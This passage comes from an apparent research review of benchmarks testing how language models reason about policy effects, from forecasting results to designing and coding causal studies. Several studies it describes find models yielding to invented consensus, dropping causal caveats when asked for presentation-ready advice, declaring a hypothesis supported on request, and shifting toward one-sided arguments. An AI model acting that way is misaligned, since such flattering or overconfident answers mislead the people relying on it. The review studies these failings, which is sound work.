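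Simple remedies did little. The third task remained harder than the second even when the prompt told models to use the first study only as background. More reasoning gave no consistent benefit either. When the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on extended thinking in Claude Haiku 4.5, on a smaller set of questions, accuracy with false signs fell by an average of 9.7 points across these comparisons.

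### Memory, general expectations and economists

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the average. It scored 90.6% on the transfer task and 80.6% on the mismatches, where the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 66.1%. Gemini may have recognized many of the papers, in which case it could have predicted the Massachusetts result, for example, without transferring anything from the Jiangxi study. When Lee and colleagues gave it 68 descriptions without the results, it named the title, an author and the journal for 77.9% of them, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.2.

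The researchers also built 101 new pairs in which the second paper came out after August 2025. Gemini's score dropped to 82.2% on these, which suggests that memory had helped it, but the new pairs also differ from the old ones in other ways. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 79.3% to 84.2%. Across the 19 models, being able to name a paper had no consistent link with getting its result right.

Remembering a study helps a model answer questions about a policy that researchers have already evaluated, but not about one that the user's country has yet to adopt. The effect there is still unknown, so the model has to rely on transfer or general expectations.

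Models can make most of these predictions correctly from general expectations alone. When they were given only the cause and the outcome, without the country, period or institutions, they correctly predicted 67.96% of the signs in the second studies. Adding that context raised the figure to 73.61%. In a separate test, raising the maximum length of the descriptions from 100 to 300 words added less than a point. The overall score is therefore not a measure of how well models understand differences between countries.

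Three economists answered ten questions from each task. On the transfer questions they scored 70.0%, against 68.9% for commercial models such as GPT and Claude on the same questions. They did better than the models on the mismatches, scoring 47.2% against 36.3%. But false signs misled the economists much more on the third task, where they scored 23.3% and the commercial models scored 50.3%. The sample is too small to rank the economists against the models, and two of the three economists co-wrote the study. The results do suggest that people also rely on the example they are given, and that some questions are hard to answer from a short description.

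To study the reasoning behind wrong answers, the researchers collected short explanations from five models and used another model, GPT-6 Luna, to sort the errors. In 26.1% of the wrong answers on the transfer task, the model had carried the first finding over without qualification. In 17.5%, it had made unsupported claims about one of the studies. The invented answer about Portugal also contains an unqualified transfer, so the first figure is the most direct evidence in EconCausal on how models argue from another place. However, it concerns a single example that the researchers supplied, and a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

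### Policies with no detectable effect

Models were worst at predicting that a study had found no significant effect. Averaged over the tasks, they got 19.16% of these cases right, compared with 77.58% of positive effects and 64.02% of negative ones. Random guessing among the four labels would get 25%.

This is understandable, in part because leading journals publish relatively few studies whose main result is no effect, so a model that almost never predicts that result loses little accuracy overall. Whether a result is significant also depends on the size of the study, which a brief description may not make clear. As in the example above, "no significant effect" can mean that the policy did nothing or that the researchers had too little data to tell.

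GPT-4o's confidence in its wrong answers is harder to excuse. Lee and colleagues removed the setting from the first task's questions and gave the model, an older one from OpenAI, the option of answering "unknown". It chose that option for only 6.8% of the economics questions and 9.4% of the finance questions. With the setting restored, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 84 points on finance studies that had found no significant effect.

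Models show a similar tendency when they propose research. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that nearly all the models tested proposed a hypothesis of no effect in fewer than 0.4% of cases. Human researchers also did so rarely, in 0.8% of cases.

In a comparison of ten countries that adopted a policy, several may show no clear change. A model that predicts an effect for every policy could sort all ten into successes and failures, and the user would think the results were more decisive than they were.

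### Surprising results and a made-up consensus

The second benchmark is He's set of 40 policy evaluations, including the one on daycare fines that increased lateness. It tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models answered correctly in 79.6% of the 8,000 trials. GPT-5.2 scored highest by far, at 96.3%, while GPT-4.1 scored 67.6%.

The average combines 98.7% accuracy on the 14 yes-or-no questions with 69.3% on the 26 directional questions. The correct answer to every yes-or-no question is "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100% on them. The directional questions offer "no significant change" as one of three options, but it is never the right answer, so they can't show whether models recognize a policy that had no effect.

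| Prompt | All questions | Directional questions | Directional questions with surprising results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 80.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Model has the role of an experienced econometrician | 68.6% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Think step by step | 95.5% | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| Fill in a structured analysis | 96.1% | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Some analysts say the policy had no effect | 57.1% | 34.2% | 41.6% |

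He argues that accuracy depends mainly on intuitiveness, meaning whether a result fits what an informed layperson would expect, and that models know the relevant facts but fail to use them when a finding is counter-intuitive. The data give this only limited support. Accuracy on directional questions was nearly the same for obvious cases (68.2%) and counter-intuitive ones (69.0%), and slightly higher for the ambiguous cases in between (72.9%).

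As evidence for the claim, He reports that differences between cases account for 67% of the remaining variation in the statistical model. But cases differ in many ways besides intuitiveness, including how clearly the question describes them and how much researchers agree about the result. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. When three people with different academic backgrounds predicted the outcomes, their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

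The wording of the questions may explain many of the errors. Models had to say what would have happened if the policy had *not* been in place. The daycare fines increased lateness, so the correct answer is "decrease". A model that recalled the study correctly but overlooked the "not" would answer "increase" and be marked wrong. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of wrong answers were "decrease", which is what misreading would produce. Misreading would also help explain why models missed almost a third of the supposedly obvious cases, and why step-by-step prompts improved their scores so much.

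The Australian gun buyback shows another problem with the wording. The benchmark classes it as obvious and gives "increase" as the right answer. But gun deaths in Australia were already falling before 1996, so a model could reasonably answer "decrease" because they would have kept falling without the buyback, only more slowly. The question doesn't specify whether to measure the change against what actually happened or against earlier years. Before-and-after comparisons cause the same confusion.

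The data better fit a weaker version of He's argument, that models may be worse at reasoning their way to a surprising result. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on obvious directional cases and by only 13.8 on counter-intuitive ones. But there are just eight counter-intuitive cases, and two of them lowered the average. Accuracy over all prompts was 39% on the daycare fines and 38% on American right-to-carry laws. The other six averaged about 79%, well above the obvious cases.

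The right-to-carry case is also a questionable test. These laws make it easier to carry a concealed gun, and the benchmark's correct answer is that they increased violent crime. The benchmark paper acknowledges that researchers still dispute this. A model that disagrees with the answer may be relying on other studies, and a good reply to a user would mention the dispute.

The last prompt in the table is the most relevant to everyday use. He calls it a fictitious consensus, although it mentions only "some analysts" who believe the policy had no meaningful effect. It attributes the observed changes to earlier trends, other policies or the wider economy, and asks whether the model agrees. Directional accuracy fell from 72.0% with the plain question to 34.2% with this prompt, about the same as random guessing among three options.

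Objections about earlier trends are often justified, as the Australian debate shows, but the prompt contained no figures for any trend. The models abandoned many correct answers because of an unsupported remark that someone could make about almost any policy. Some of the fall may come from the prompt's second question, whether the outcome would have been "essentially the same" without the policy, since this wording suggests the answer "no significant change".

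The econometrician prompt had a milder effect in the same direction, and 65% of the errors under it were predictions of "no significant change". So the reluctance to predict null effects in EconCausal can change with the prompt, and models wrongly predict null effects when a prompt sets a skeptical tone.

### Findings that divide left and right

People often cite other countries in arguments about how much governments should intervene in the economy, so a political lean in a model's expectations could affect its comparisons. Several members of the EconCausal team looked for such a lean in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026). They had four models label each of the 10,490 findings with the sign a supporter of government intervention would expect and the sign a supporter of free markets would expect. For instance, free-market supporters would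 expect a minimum wage to reduce jobs, while supporters of intervention would expect employment to hold up. The two expectations differed for 1,056 findings. Two economists checked a sample of the classifications and accepted more than 93%.

In 878 of the contested findings, the study's result matched one of the two expectations. Of these, 507 favored intervention and 371 favored the market. Across 20 models, accuracy averaged 70.3% on the first group and 59.8% on the second, a gap of 10.5 points. Seventeen of the models were more accurate when the result favored intervention. The other three were more accurate when it favored the market: Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 points and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.4 points.

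Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because market-friendly findings are harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each finding, then compared 352 findings from each side, matched on difficulty and subject. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.5 points. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because a model's ratings may miss what makes a question hard for other models. A separate analysis accounted for models predicting positive effects better than negative ones, and most of the gap remained.

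The gap could also arise without any ideology. Of the 878 findings, 57.7% favored intervention. A model that had learned only this proportion, and gave the pro-intervention answer at random 57.7% of the time, would be right about 57.7% of the pro-intervention findings and 42.3% of the rest, a gap of 15.4 points. Among the real models' predictions that matched either view, 59.5% favored intervention, only slightly more than the share of findings that did. Much of the gap could therefore come from learning which results are common in leading journals, though those journals may themselves be slanted if some results are easier to publish.

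Whatever the cause, a user would get less reliable answers about some policies than others. The gap was 20.2 points for healthcare and 14.7 for welfare and redistribution, but only 1.0 for trade. People often look abroad for evidence on healthcare and welfare. The models had no countries to choose from, so the study doesn't show that they choose countries to suit a political view. It does suggest that anyone testing for this could compare policies whose foreign results please the left with policies whose foreign results please the right.

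The lean also seems to be changing. In Alibaba's Qwen models, it was already present after the first stage of training and grew when developers tuned the models to follow instructions. But the most recent commercial models in the study had moved towards the market side.

### Newer models and results they could not have seen

The models in these three studies are several generations old. The best evidence on their successors comes from Vivalt (2026), *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* Economists often register a plan before they run an experiment. Vivalt gave models these plans and asked for closed-book forecasts of the size of each effect. The forecasts were compared with results that came out after each model's training data ended, so that models could not simply recall the results. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

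OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, answered the 862 questions whose results appeared from May 2026 onwards. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, where a standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between people. Its average squared error was 47% lower than if it had predicted no effect every time, and 39% lower than if it had predicted the average effect in the other papers. It did somewhat better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on the same questions.

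Forecasting an effect's size avoids some of the trouble with labels, because a model can predict a very small effect without having to label it as no effect. The six models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For all but the oldest model, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and results with wider ranges were harder to predict. Those five models were much better calibrated than GPT-4o, which was overconfident in EconCausal, although Vivalt did not report separately on effects that turned out to be near zero.

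These results may not apply to national policies. Nearly all the papers report randomized experiments, often on interventions such as tutoring software or medication reminders, and the models received detailed research plans. National laws can rarely be randomized, and users don't normally supply a research protocol. The models also received no finding from another country, so the study can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would rely too heavily on one, as the older models did.

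*HouseholdBench* (2026) tests how well models predict households' responses to economic changes, including policy changes. On the policy questions, leading models beat a forecast of no change. Claude Fable 5.1 performed nearly as well as statistical models that researchers trained separately for each task.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) provides rare evidence on many countries at once, but it tests small, older models. It uses data from an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw either one of eleven messages about climate change or none. Three models, including GPT-4o-mini, simulated these people's answers from their profiles. The simulated answers were about as accurate as predictions from simple regressions. But when Li and Ji used them to estimate the effects of the messages, the errors were around 9 points,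 compared with 4 for the regressions.

The models' errors in estimating effects also varied much more between countries than their errors in simulating answers. For GPT-4o-mini, only Chile, China and Portugal were among both the ten countries with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effect estimates. A model can therefore realistically simulate what people in a country think and still be wrong about how they would respond to something new.

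## Tests that ask models to design or run a causal study

A model may correctly predict that a subsidy increased take-up without being able to design a study that would show it. To test this, researchers give a model a policy or a dataset and ask it to plan a study, and sometimes to write and run the code. Most of these tests concern one country or places within it, so they show whether a model can build a counterfactual when asked to, but cover only part of what a comparison between countries requires.

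### Choosing a method

Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *InterveneBench*, turned 744 published policy studies into design problems. The model reads about the policy, its region and dates, and the available data. It then defines the treated and comparison groups, lists the variables and picks one of five methods. Of the 744 studies, 283 used difference-in-differences and 100 used synthetic control. The rest used three methods that are less common in comparisons between countries:

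- Instrumental variables (218 studies) relies on something that changes who gets the policy but affects the outcome in no other way, such as a lottery for places in a program.
- Regression discontinuity (120) compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as towns on either side of the population at which a law applies.
- Matching (23) compares treated cases with untreated ones that seemed about equally likely to be treated.

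Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares each answer with the published design and gives up to 45 points, 10 of them for the method. Shi and colleagues took their main results from the 74 studies published in 2025, which the models were less likely to have memorized. GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, and chose the published method 49.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on method, with 54.1%.

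These scores are low. A program that always answered difference-in-differences, the method used in 42 of the 74 studies, would have got 56.8% of the methods right, more than any of the twelve models. On the 670 older studies, the same program would have scored only 36.0% and GPT-5.1 scored 52.9%, so GPT-5.1 was doing more than guessing the most common method. Its overall score on the older studies was much higher, at 0.746, which Shi and colleagues attribute to memory. If so, GPT-5.1 remembered the studies' variables and groups better than their methods.

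Shi and colleagues also built STRIDES, a system in which seven copies of a model take different roles. One proposes a theory, for example, another picks a method, and a critic looks for violated assumptions. It raised GPT-5.1's overall score to 0.665. They also broke down GPT-5.1's choices by method:

| Published method | Studies | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 in STRIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 42 | 57.1% | 71.4% |
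| Instrumental variables | 15 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 7 | 57.1% | 71.4% |
| Synthetic control | 7 | 42.9% | 71.4% |
| Matching | 3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The result for synthetic control is three correct choices out of seven, or five with STRIDES, and seven cases are too few to show much. The table also conflicts with the paper's main results. It implies that STRIDES raised GPT-5.1's accuracy in choosing a method from 51% to 70%, but the main results show a rise from 49.3% to only 51.5%. They show a clearer benefit for some other models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 47.7% to 64.6%.

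A more basic limitation of STRIDES is that its critic checks for problems, such as non-parallel trends, in data that another copy of the model made up. This can expose a design that contradicts itself, but it can't show how drug deaths were changing in Portugal before 2001.

### More than one valid design

A model can also lose points for a reasonable design that differs from the published one. One problem in the benchmark concerns whether a more skilled research workforce made supply chains more resilient in 30 Chinese provinces. The reference answer uses instrumental variables, with each province's workforce in the previous year as the instrument. GPT-5.1 wrote that the standard methods fitted poorly because no policy had started on a particular date and every province had some skilled workers. It proposed a machine-learning method that adjusts for many characteristics of the provinces.

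GPT-5.1 ignored the instruction to pick from the five methods, and the scoring rule gives such an answer no points for method. But its objection was sensible. The reference design is also questionable, because whatever gave a province both a skilled workforce and strong supply chains last year is probably still there this year.

Experts disagree about analysis even when they share the data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams use the same survey data from many countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) replied that the teams had tested several hypotheses, because they could choose among different measures of immigration and six policy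 areas, from pensions to housing. Immigration could affect support for pensions and housing differently, so some of the spread may reflect real differences in its effects.

AI analysts given the same data disagree about as much as human teams do. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) found this with 150 Claude Code agents testing six hypotheses on stock market data, and *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found it with four models from Anthropic and Alibaba. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of those analyses passed an independent AI review of their methods, so most of the disagreement probably didn't come from obvious errors.

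GPT-5.1's score of 49.3% therefore does not mean that 49.3% of its designs were sound. A score for economists who attempted the same problems would make it easier to interpret. Still, some designs are bad by any standard, such as a before-and-after comparison that ignores the pre-trend.

### The right method with the wrong details

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026) gave a model real data as well as a question in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*. The benchmark's 174 questions use 139 datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. They scored identification separately from estimation, which is the calculation itself. Identification covers the choice of method and all its parts, such as the treatment, the outcome and the control variables, which adjust for other differences between cases. The model, GPT-5.3, could inspect the data and run code.

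| Reference method | Whole design right | Right method | Median error in the estimate | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 59.7% | 94.0% | 9.7% | 67 |
| Instrumental variables | 36.4% | 86.4% | 50.1% | 22 |
| Adjusting for measured differences | 30.0% | 40.0% | 4.0% | 40 |
| Regression discontinuity | 11.4% | 95.5% | 21.0% | 44 |
| All, including one randomized trial | 37.9% | 81.0% | 13.5% | 174 |

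GPT-5.3 named the right method in 81.0% of cases but got the whole design right in only 37.9%. Part of that gap comes from terminology. In 28 of the 44 regression discontinuity questions, it gave the effect a different technical name from the one in the reference answer. The method score is also a little misleading, because 24 of the 33 wrong choices came from one group of textbook questions about a study of home visits to infants, which GPT-5.3 mistook for a randomized experiment. Excluding those 24 questions, it chose the right method on 141 of 150, or 94%.

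Missing control variables were a more serious problem, appearing in 42 of the 108 incorrect designs. In one example that compares countries directly, GPT-5.3 used no control variables for either of two questions about the effect of parliamentary gender quotas on public health spending. The reference design adjusts for earlier values of five country characteristics, including trade, oil and foreign aid. If countries receiving more aid were more likely to adopt quotas and also used the aid to build clinics, health spending would have grown faster in the adopters even without quotas. A simple difference-in-differences would then include the extra spending in its estimate of the quotas' effect.

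The estimates were often close to the reference answers despite the mistakes in design. They fell within the reference answer's 95% confidence interval for 83.3% of questions, and only two questions had estimates showing a clear effect in the opposite direction. Omitting a control does little damage if it matters little in that dataset, but a user can't tell from the estimate alone whether that was the case. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that other designs may be defensible, and they plan to add synthetic control to the benchmark.

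### Code that runs but gives the wrong answer

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALVERIFY*, followed models further, from choosing a design to producing an estimate. They score four layers separately, because passing one doesn't guarantee passing the next:

- Method recognition: whether the model names the right type of design.
- Design specification: whether it correctly defines the effect, the groups and the assumptions.
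- Implementation: whether its code runs.
- Recovery: whether its estimate matches the one that a reference program gets from the same data.

The benchmark covers difference-in-differences, event studies (which track an outcome before and after a dated event), instrumental variables and regression discontinuity. It leaves out synthetic control, which is often the natural choice when a single country adopts a policy.

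In one part, seven models each wrote code for 100 artificial datasets. Of the 700 programs, 426 ran without error, but 66 of those (15.5%) failed verification. In 40 cases the estimate was off by more than half, and in the other 26 the output contained no usable estimate. One older model from the Chinese company Moonshot produced 35 of the 66 failures, and without it the failure rate drops to 8.1%. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, failed on 6 of the 94 programs that ran. With all seven models included, allowing an error of only 10% raises the failure rate to 27.2%.

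These errors were hard to detect from the written answers. In a simple keyword check, the text gave the true direction of the effect in 67.8% of the correct analyses and 60.0% of the incorrect ones. Agreement between models is also an unreliable check. In an earlier trial, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model made the same mistake, and both reported an effect of 5.075 when the reference was 1.428.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much the design matters. Nine models read descriptions of 23 real papers and committed to a design before seeing any data. They wrote code for artificial data with the same structure as the paper's. The models recovered both the estimate and its standard error in 15.0% of cases. When they received the reference design and its execution conventions, such as the units and the type of standard error, the rate rose to 51.5%.

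The conventions account for an unknown part of this gain. A model could hardly have guessed some of them, and knowing them does not show whether it understands causes. Claude models also helped write the reference designs. Excluding the two Claude models tested, the gain was from 9.3% to 39.4%. The gain also appeared on six new papers, but on the two most recent it came entirely from the Claude models.

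Recovery still failed in 48.5% of cases when models were given the reference design, but this reflects the coding conditions more than causal reasoning. Models had one attempt, a limit on length and no specialist statistics packages. Where a model's code ran with both designs, recovery rose from 35.9% with its own design to 98.5% with the reference design. Most of the remaining failures were therefore probably programs that didn't run. Such failures are easy to notice, and in ordinary use a model could often correct them. In a separate small trial on the artificial datasets, GPT-5 fixed 18 of its 28 failed analyses after being told once that they had failed.

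Scoring the designs was also difficult, because the pass rate depended heavily on which mismatches counted. Initially, 23 of 187 designs (12%) matched the reference on every important point. AI reviewers, following rules set by the researchers, then dropped mismatches over details that the descriptions had left open, and 140 designs (75%) passed.

A pilot tested GPT-5.6, a newer model, on six of the papers, and it named the right type of design for all six. The researchers set one paper aside because its units were ambiguous. For three of the other five, GPT-5.6 recovered the estimate on every dataset where its code ran. For the fourth, it chose a substantially different design and was wrong every time. For the fifth, its design required at least 120 days of earlier data, but the dataset contained only 60. With the reference designs, it succeeded on every dataset for all six papers. Six papers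 are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that newer models may have more trouble with the details of a design than with carrying it out.

### Conclusions that don't follow the data

A model can calculate an effect correctly and still base its reported conclusion on something else. Du, Chen and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, which introduced the CausalPitfalls benchmark in May 2025. They made up data on a drink's health effects and asked three models whether the drink was beneficial or harmful, changing its name between HealthPlus and UltraSugar while keeping the data the same.

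| Name of the drink | True effect in the data | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthPlus | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Beneficial | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |
| HealthPlus | Harmful | Beneficial | Beneficial | Beneficial |
| UltraSugar | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Beneficial |

GPT-4o and Gemini based their answers on the name, while Claude answered "beneficial" every time. All three were right in two cases out of four. Policies also have names and reputations, so a model that expects decriminalization to succeed, or to fail, might read the same death rates differently depending on what it calls the law. The test used one invented example and models that are now old, so it shows that the error can happen but gives little evidence of how common it is.

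Results are mixed on whether newer agents reach different conclusions when a prompt gives them a prior belief. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents told to hold opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in fields including political science and public health. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 twenty times each on the immigration data from Breznau and colleagues' study. Agents prompted with an anti-immigration view changed some of their methods, but their overall estimates and conclusions did not shift.

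This is the most relevant test of newer models here, because the agents had to analyze data from many countries and choose the methods themselves. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, compared with 16 per team in a sample of the human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the humans', and in all three groups most estimates could not be distinguished from zero. Both agents also tried to reproduce the country-level results of an earlier paper on the same question. Using only the paper's description of its methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 69% of the results and Codex matched 78%. With the original code, both could reproduce the results exactly.

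When the prompt told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Its estimates hardly changed, so checking them alone would not have revealed the problem. Sound practice is to set a rule in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. Under this prompt, Claude Code tended to omit such a rule and simply declare support.

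### Methods that models use only when told

CausalPitfalls also tested whether models notice a problem without a hint. One of its 15 challenges involves Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data reverses within every group. Suppose 100 cities adopt a policy and 100 don't, and most of the adopters are rich:

| Cities that improved | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | 56 of 80 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
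| Poor | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Cities that adopt the policy do better overall than cities that don't, but they do worse when rich and poor cities are compared separately. City wealth is a confounder, meaning that it affects both who adopts the policy and how well they do. Adopters look successful only because rich cities adopt the policy more often and improve more often with or without it.

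Du and colleagues asked each question in five versions with progressively fewer hints. The table describes the wording for Simpson's paradox and gives the average score over all 15 challenges for OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the ten models.

| Hints in the question | Score without code | Score with code |
|---|---|---|
| Names the confounder, the paradox and how to adjust | 60.7% | 56.7% |
| Names the confounder and the paradox | 54.1% | 49.7% |
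| Asks the model to account for "relevant confounders" | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| Mentions "potential confounders" | 30.7% | 34.3% |
| Asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome | 17.8% | 32.8% |

Without code, the score fell by 43 percentage points between the most and the least helpful versions of the question. The grading may exaggerate the fall, since the easier versions spell out more of what a full answer should contain, such as adjusted rates. But a user who doesn't know about confounders can't ask the model to account for them. If the model doesn't raise the issue, the user gets the answer in the bottom row of the city table.

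Models also scored poorly on external validity, the benchmark's term for whether a finding holds in other populations and settings. The ten models averaged about 17% on it without code, although o4-mini reached 44%, slightly above its average for the whole benchmark.

The other benchmarks strongly hint at causal methods by giving the model a role before the question. The InterveneBench prompt calls the model a distinguished researcher specializing in causal inference. GPT-5.3 had the role of a "meticulous causal inference research assistant" for Sawarni and colleagues' questions, and the models in CausalVerify had to act as applied econometricians. Someone who asks a chatbot whether Portugal's drug reform worked provides no such role, and usually no data. High scores on these benchmarks therefore show that a model can use a method on request, but it may still leave that method out of an ordinary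 answer.

Researchers could measure this gap by asking a model how to estimate a policy's effect and, in a separate conversation, asking the same model whether the policy worked. They could then count how often the model recommends checking the pre-trend in the first conversation but doesn't mention it in the second.

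## Experiments that change how the question is put

To test whether a model leaves out methods it knows, researchers can keep the evidence the same and change only the request. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) did this with figures about companies. Other experiments add one-sided arguments, the user's opinion or an objection. None of these experiments tests comparisons between countries, so they are only indirect evidence about them.

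### The same figures for analysis and for a meeting

Okumura wrote six scenarios about organizations that had adopted generative AI. In each one, AI use is associated with a good result, but the figures can't show that AI caused it. In the academic version of each scenario, the user asks the model to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". In the advisory version, the user gives the same figures, asks what management should do, and requests an answer that can be presented at a meeting. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, answered each version ten times, giving 480 answers in total.

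Each answer got a score from 0 to 3:

- 0: treats the pattern as cause and effect, with no reservation.
- 1: adds only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully".
- 2: names a specific alternative explanation, such as another change at the same time.
- 3: also explains what is missing, such as a control group.

Okumura counted a score of 2 or 3 as "causal caution". In the academic version, Gemini showed it in 91.7% of answers and the other three models in all of theirs. In the advisory version, the figure was 6.7% for Gemini and between 16.7% and 18.3% for the others. This standard is slightly looser than requiring an answer to withhold a causal claim, because an answer can name another explanation and still recommend the AI.

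The averages hide a large difference between scenarios.

| Pattern in the figures | Main problem | Advisory answers with causal caution, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports took 40% less time after adoption | Workflows improved at the same time | 34 |
| Labor costs fell 15% at adopting firms | Adopters differ in size and industry | 0 |
| Teams using AI made more accurate investment decisions | "Accuracy" is hard to measure, and better teams may choose AI | 1 |
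| A think tank using AI wrote more reports | Its culture and staff may explain this | 0 |
| Firms with AI agents held fewer meetings | They may have adopted AI in order to cut meetings | 0 |
| Management decisions got faster after adoption | No control group, and other things changed over time | 0 |

The last scenario is a plain before-and-after comparison, and no model questioned it in any advisory answer. The first scenario also compares before and after, but its advisory prompt was more open. The user was considering AI for their own company, used another firm's case as a reference, and asked, "How should we judge this?" In the other five prompts, the user mostly took the decision for granted and asked, for example, how to explain it effectively.

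The open prompt resembles a question about whether to copy Portugal's reform. This suggests that someone who asks how to judge the reform may get a more careful answer than someone who asks for help presenting it. But the evidence comes from a single scenario, and Okumura noticed the difference in wording only after seeing the results.

Only the academic prompt mentions causal relationships, so the experiment changed two things at once. The mention of causes may matter more than the academic setting. Testing an advisory prompt that mentions causes would help separate the two effects.

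Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers, including its own. Okumura graded 50 without seeing the model's scores and agreed on 90%, but all 50 were Opus 4.7's own advisory answers. Grading errors would still have to be very large to explain a drop of more than 80 percentage points in every model. The small number of scenarios is a bigger limitation, because asking the same question ten times shows how consistent a model is but doesn't show how it would handle a new topic.

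Models could do better or worse on national policy than on Okumura's companies. Their training data includes criticism of famous claims about Portugal and Australia, so their answers might mention problems with those cases unprompted, but it had no such criticism for Okumura's companies. However, Okumura's prompts included the figures, while someone asking about foreign drug laws often relies on the model to supply them. The prompts were also all in Japanese, and results could differ in other languages.

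### What a reminder brings back

In a second experiment, Okumura ran the advisory prompts again and followed each answer with the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Causal caution then appeared in 71.4% of the cases where Gemini's first answer had lacked it. The figure was 91.8% for Sonnet, 98.0% for Opus and 100% for GPT-5.5.

The reminder didn't mention any particular problem, so the models had to identify the missing control group or the simultaneous change themselves. This is good evidence that they were already able to make these points when they left them out of their first answers.

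This doesn't show that models can judge how strong evidence is. The figures were inadequate in all six scenarios, so a model that raised the same doubts about any data would have got a perfect score. A harder test would add a scenario in which a company introduced AI in 100 randomly chosen offices and compared them with 100 others. A good answer would accept that AI probably caused the difference. Models can be too ready to doubt, as they were when He's prompt mentioned analysts who thought a policy had no effect.

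A request to reconsider also suggests that the user is unhappy with the first answer. Okumura didn't test a reminder without the word "causal", or put the reminder in the original prompt. The scores also don't measure whether the models changed their recommendations, so an answer could list three confounders and still recommend that the company go ahead.

### Arguments for one side

People often include arguments in their questions, and web search adds more. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how much these arguments change a model's position. It used 107 disputed American issues and about a thousand human-written arguments from the Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website. The questions were neutrally worded and came with no arguments, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Of the nine models tested, all now old,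 five answered questions on all 107 issues. The other four, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, covered only the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

Some of the changes were large. When given no arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It always favored removal after reading only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against it. Llama 3.1 405B always took a negative view of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when every argument was against it. When one argument in the law's favor was added, it took a negative view only 6.7% of the time.

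Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that models are "open-minded on most issues", but their scores suggest more resistance. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a change counts only if the model's most common answer flips. A model that started out certain and always followed the side with more arguments would score 33, because half of the uneven sets support its original view. One that changed its answer only when every argument was against it would score 11. The five models that covered all the issues scored between 5.2 and 7.1, which suggests that many firm positions did not change.

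Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, found a similar mixture. The study covers 30 disputed topics in history, politics and religion, with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side of each. Five open-weight models answered every question 50 times, and the study used each model's most common answer to each question. When asked a yes-or-no question with no arguments, the models took the arguments' side in 19 of 150 combinations of model and topic. When a paragraph with the arguments came before the question, they did so in 59. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed the most, from 4 of the 30 topics to 18. But across the study's formats, most answers did not change to the arguments' side.

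Cisneros-Velarde also replaced the arguments with ones about other topics, which weakened the effect. He interprets this as evidence that the models responded to the content of the arguments and not out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The result doesn't quite establish this, because a sycophantic model would also respond less to unrelated arguments. It could infer the user's probable view of a law from three arguments against it, but not from three arguments about another subject.

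### The user's view and the model's own

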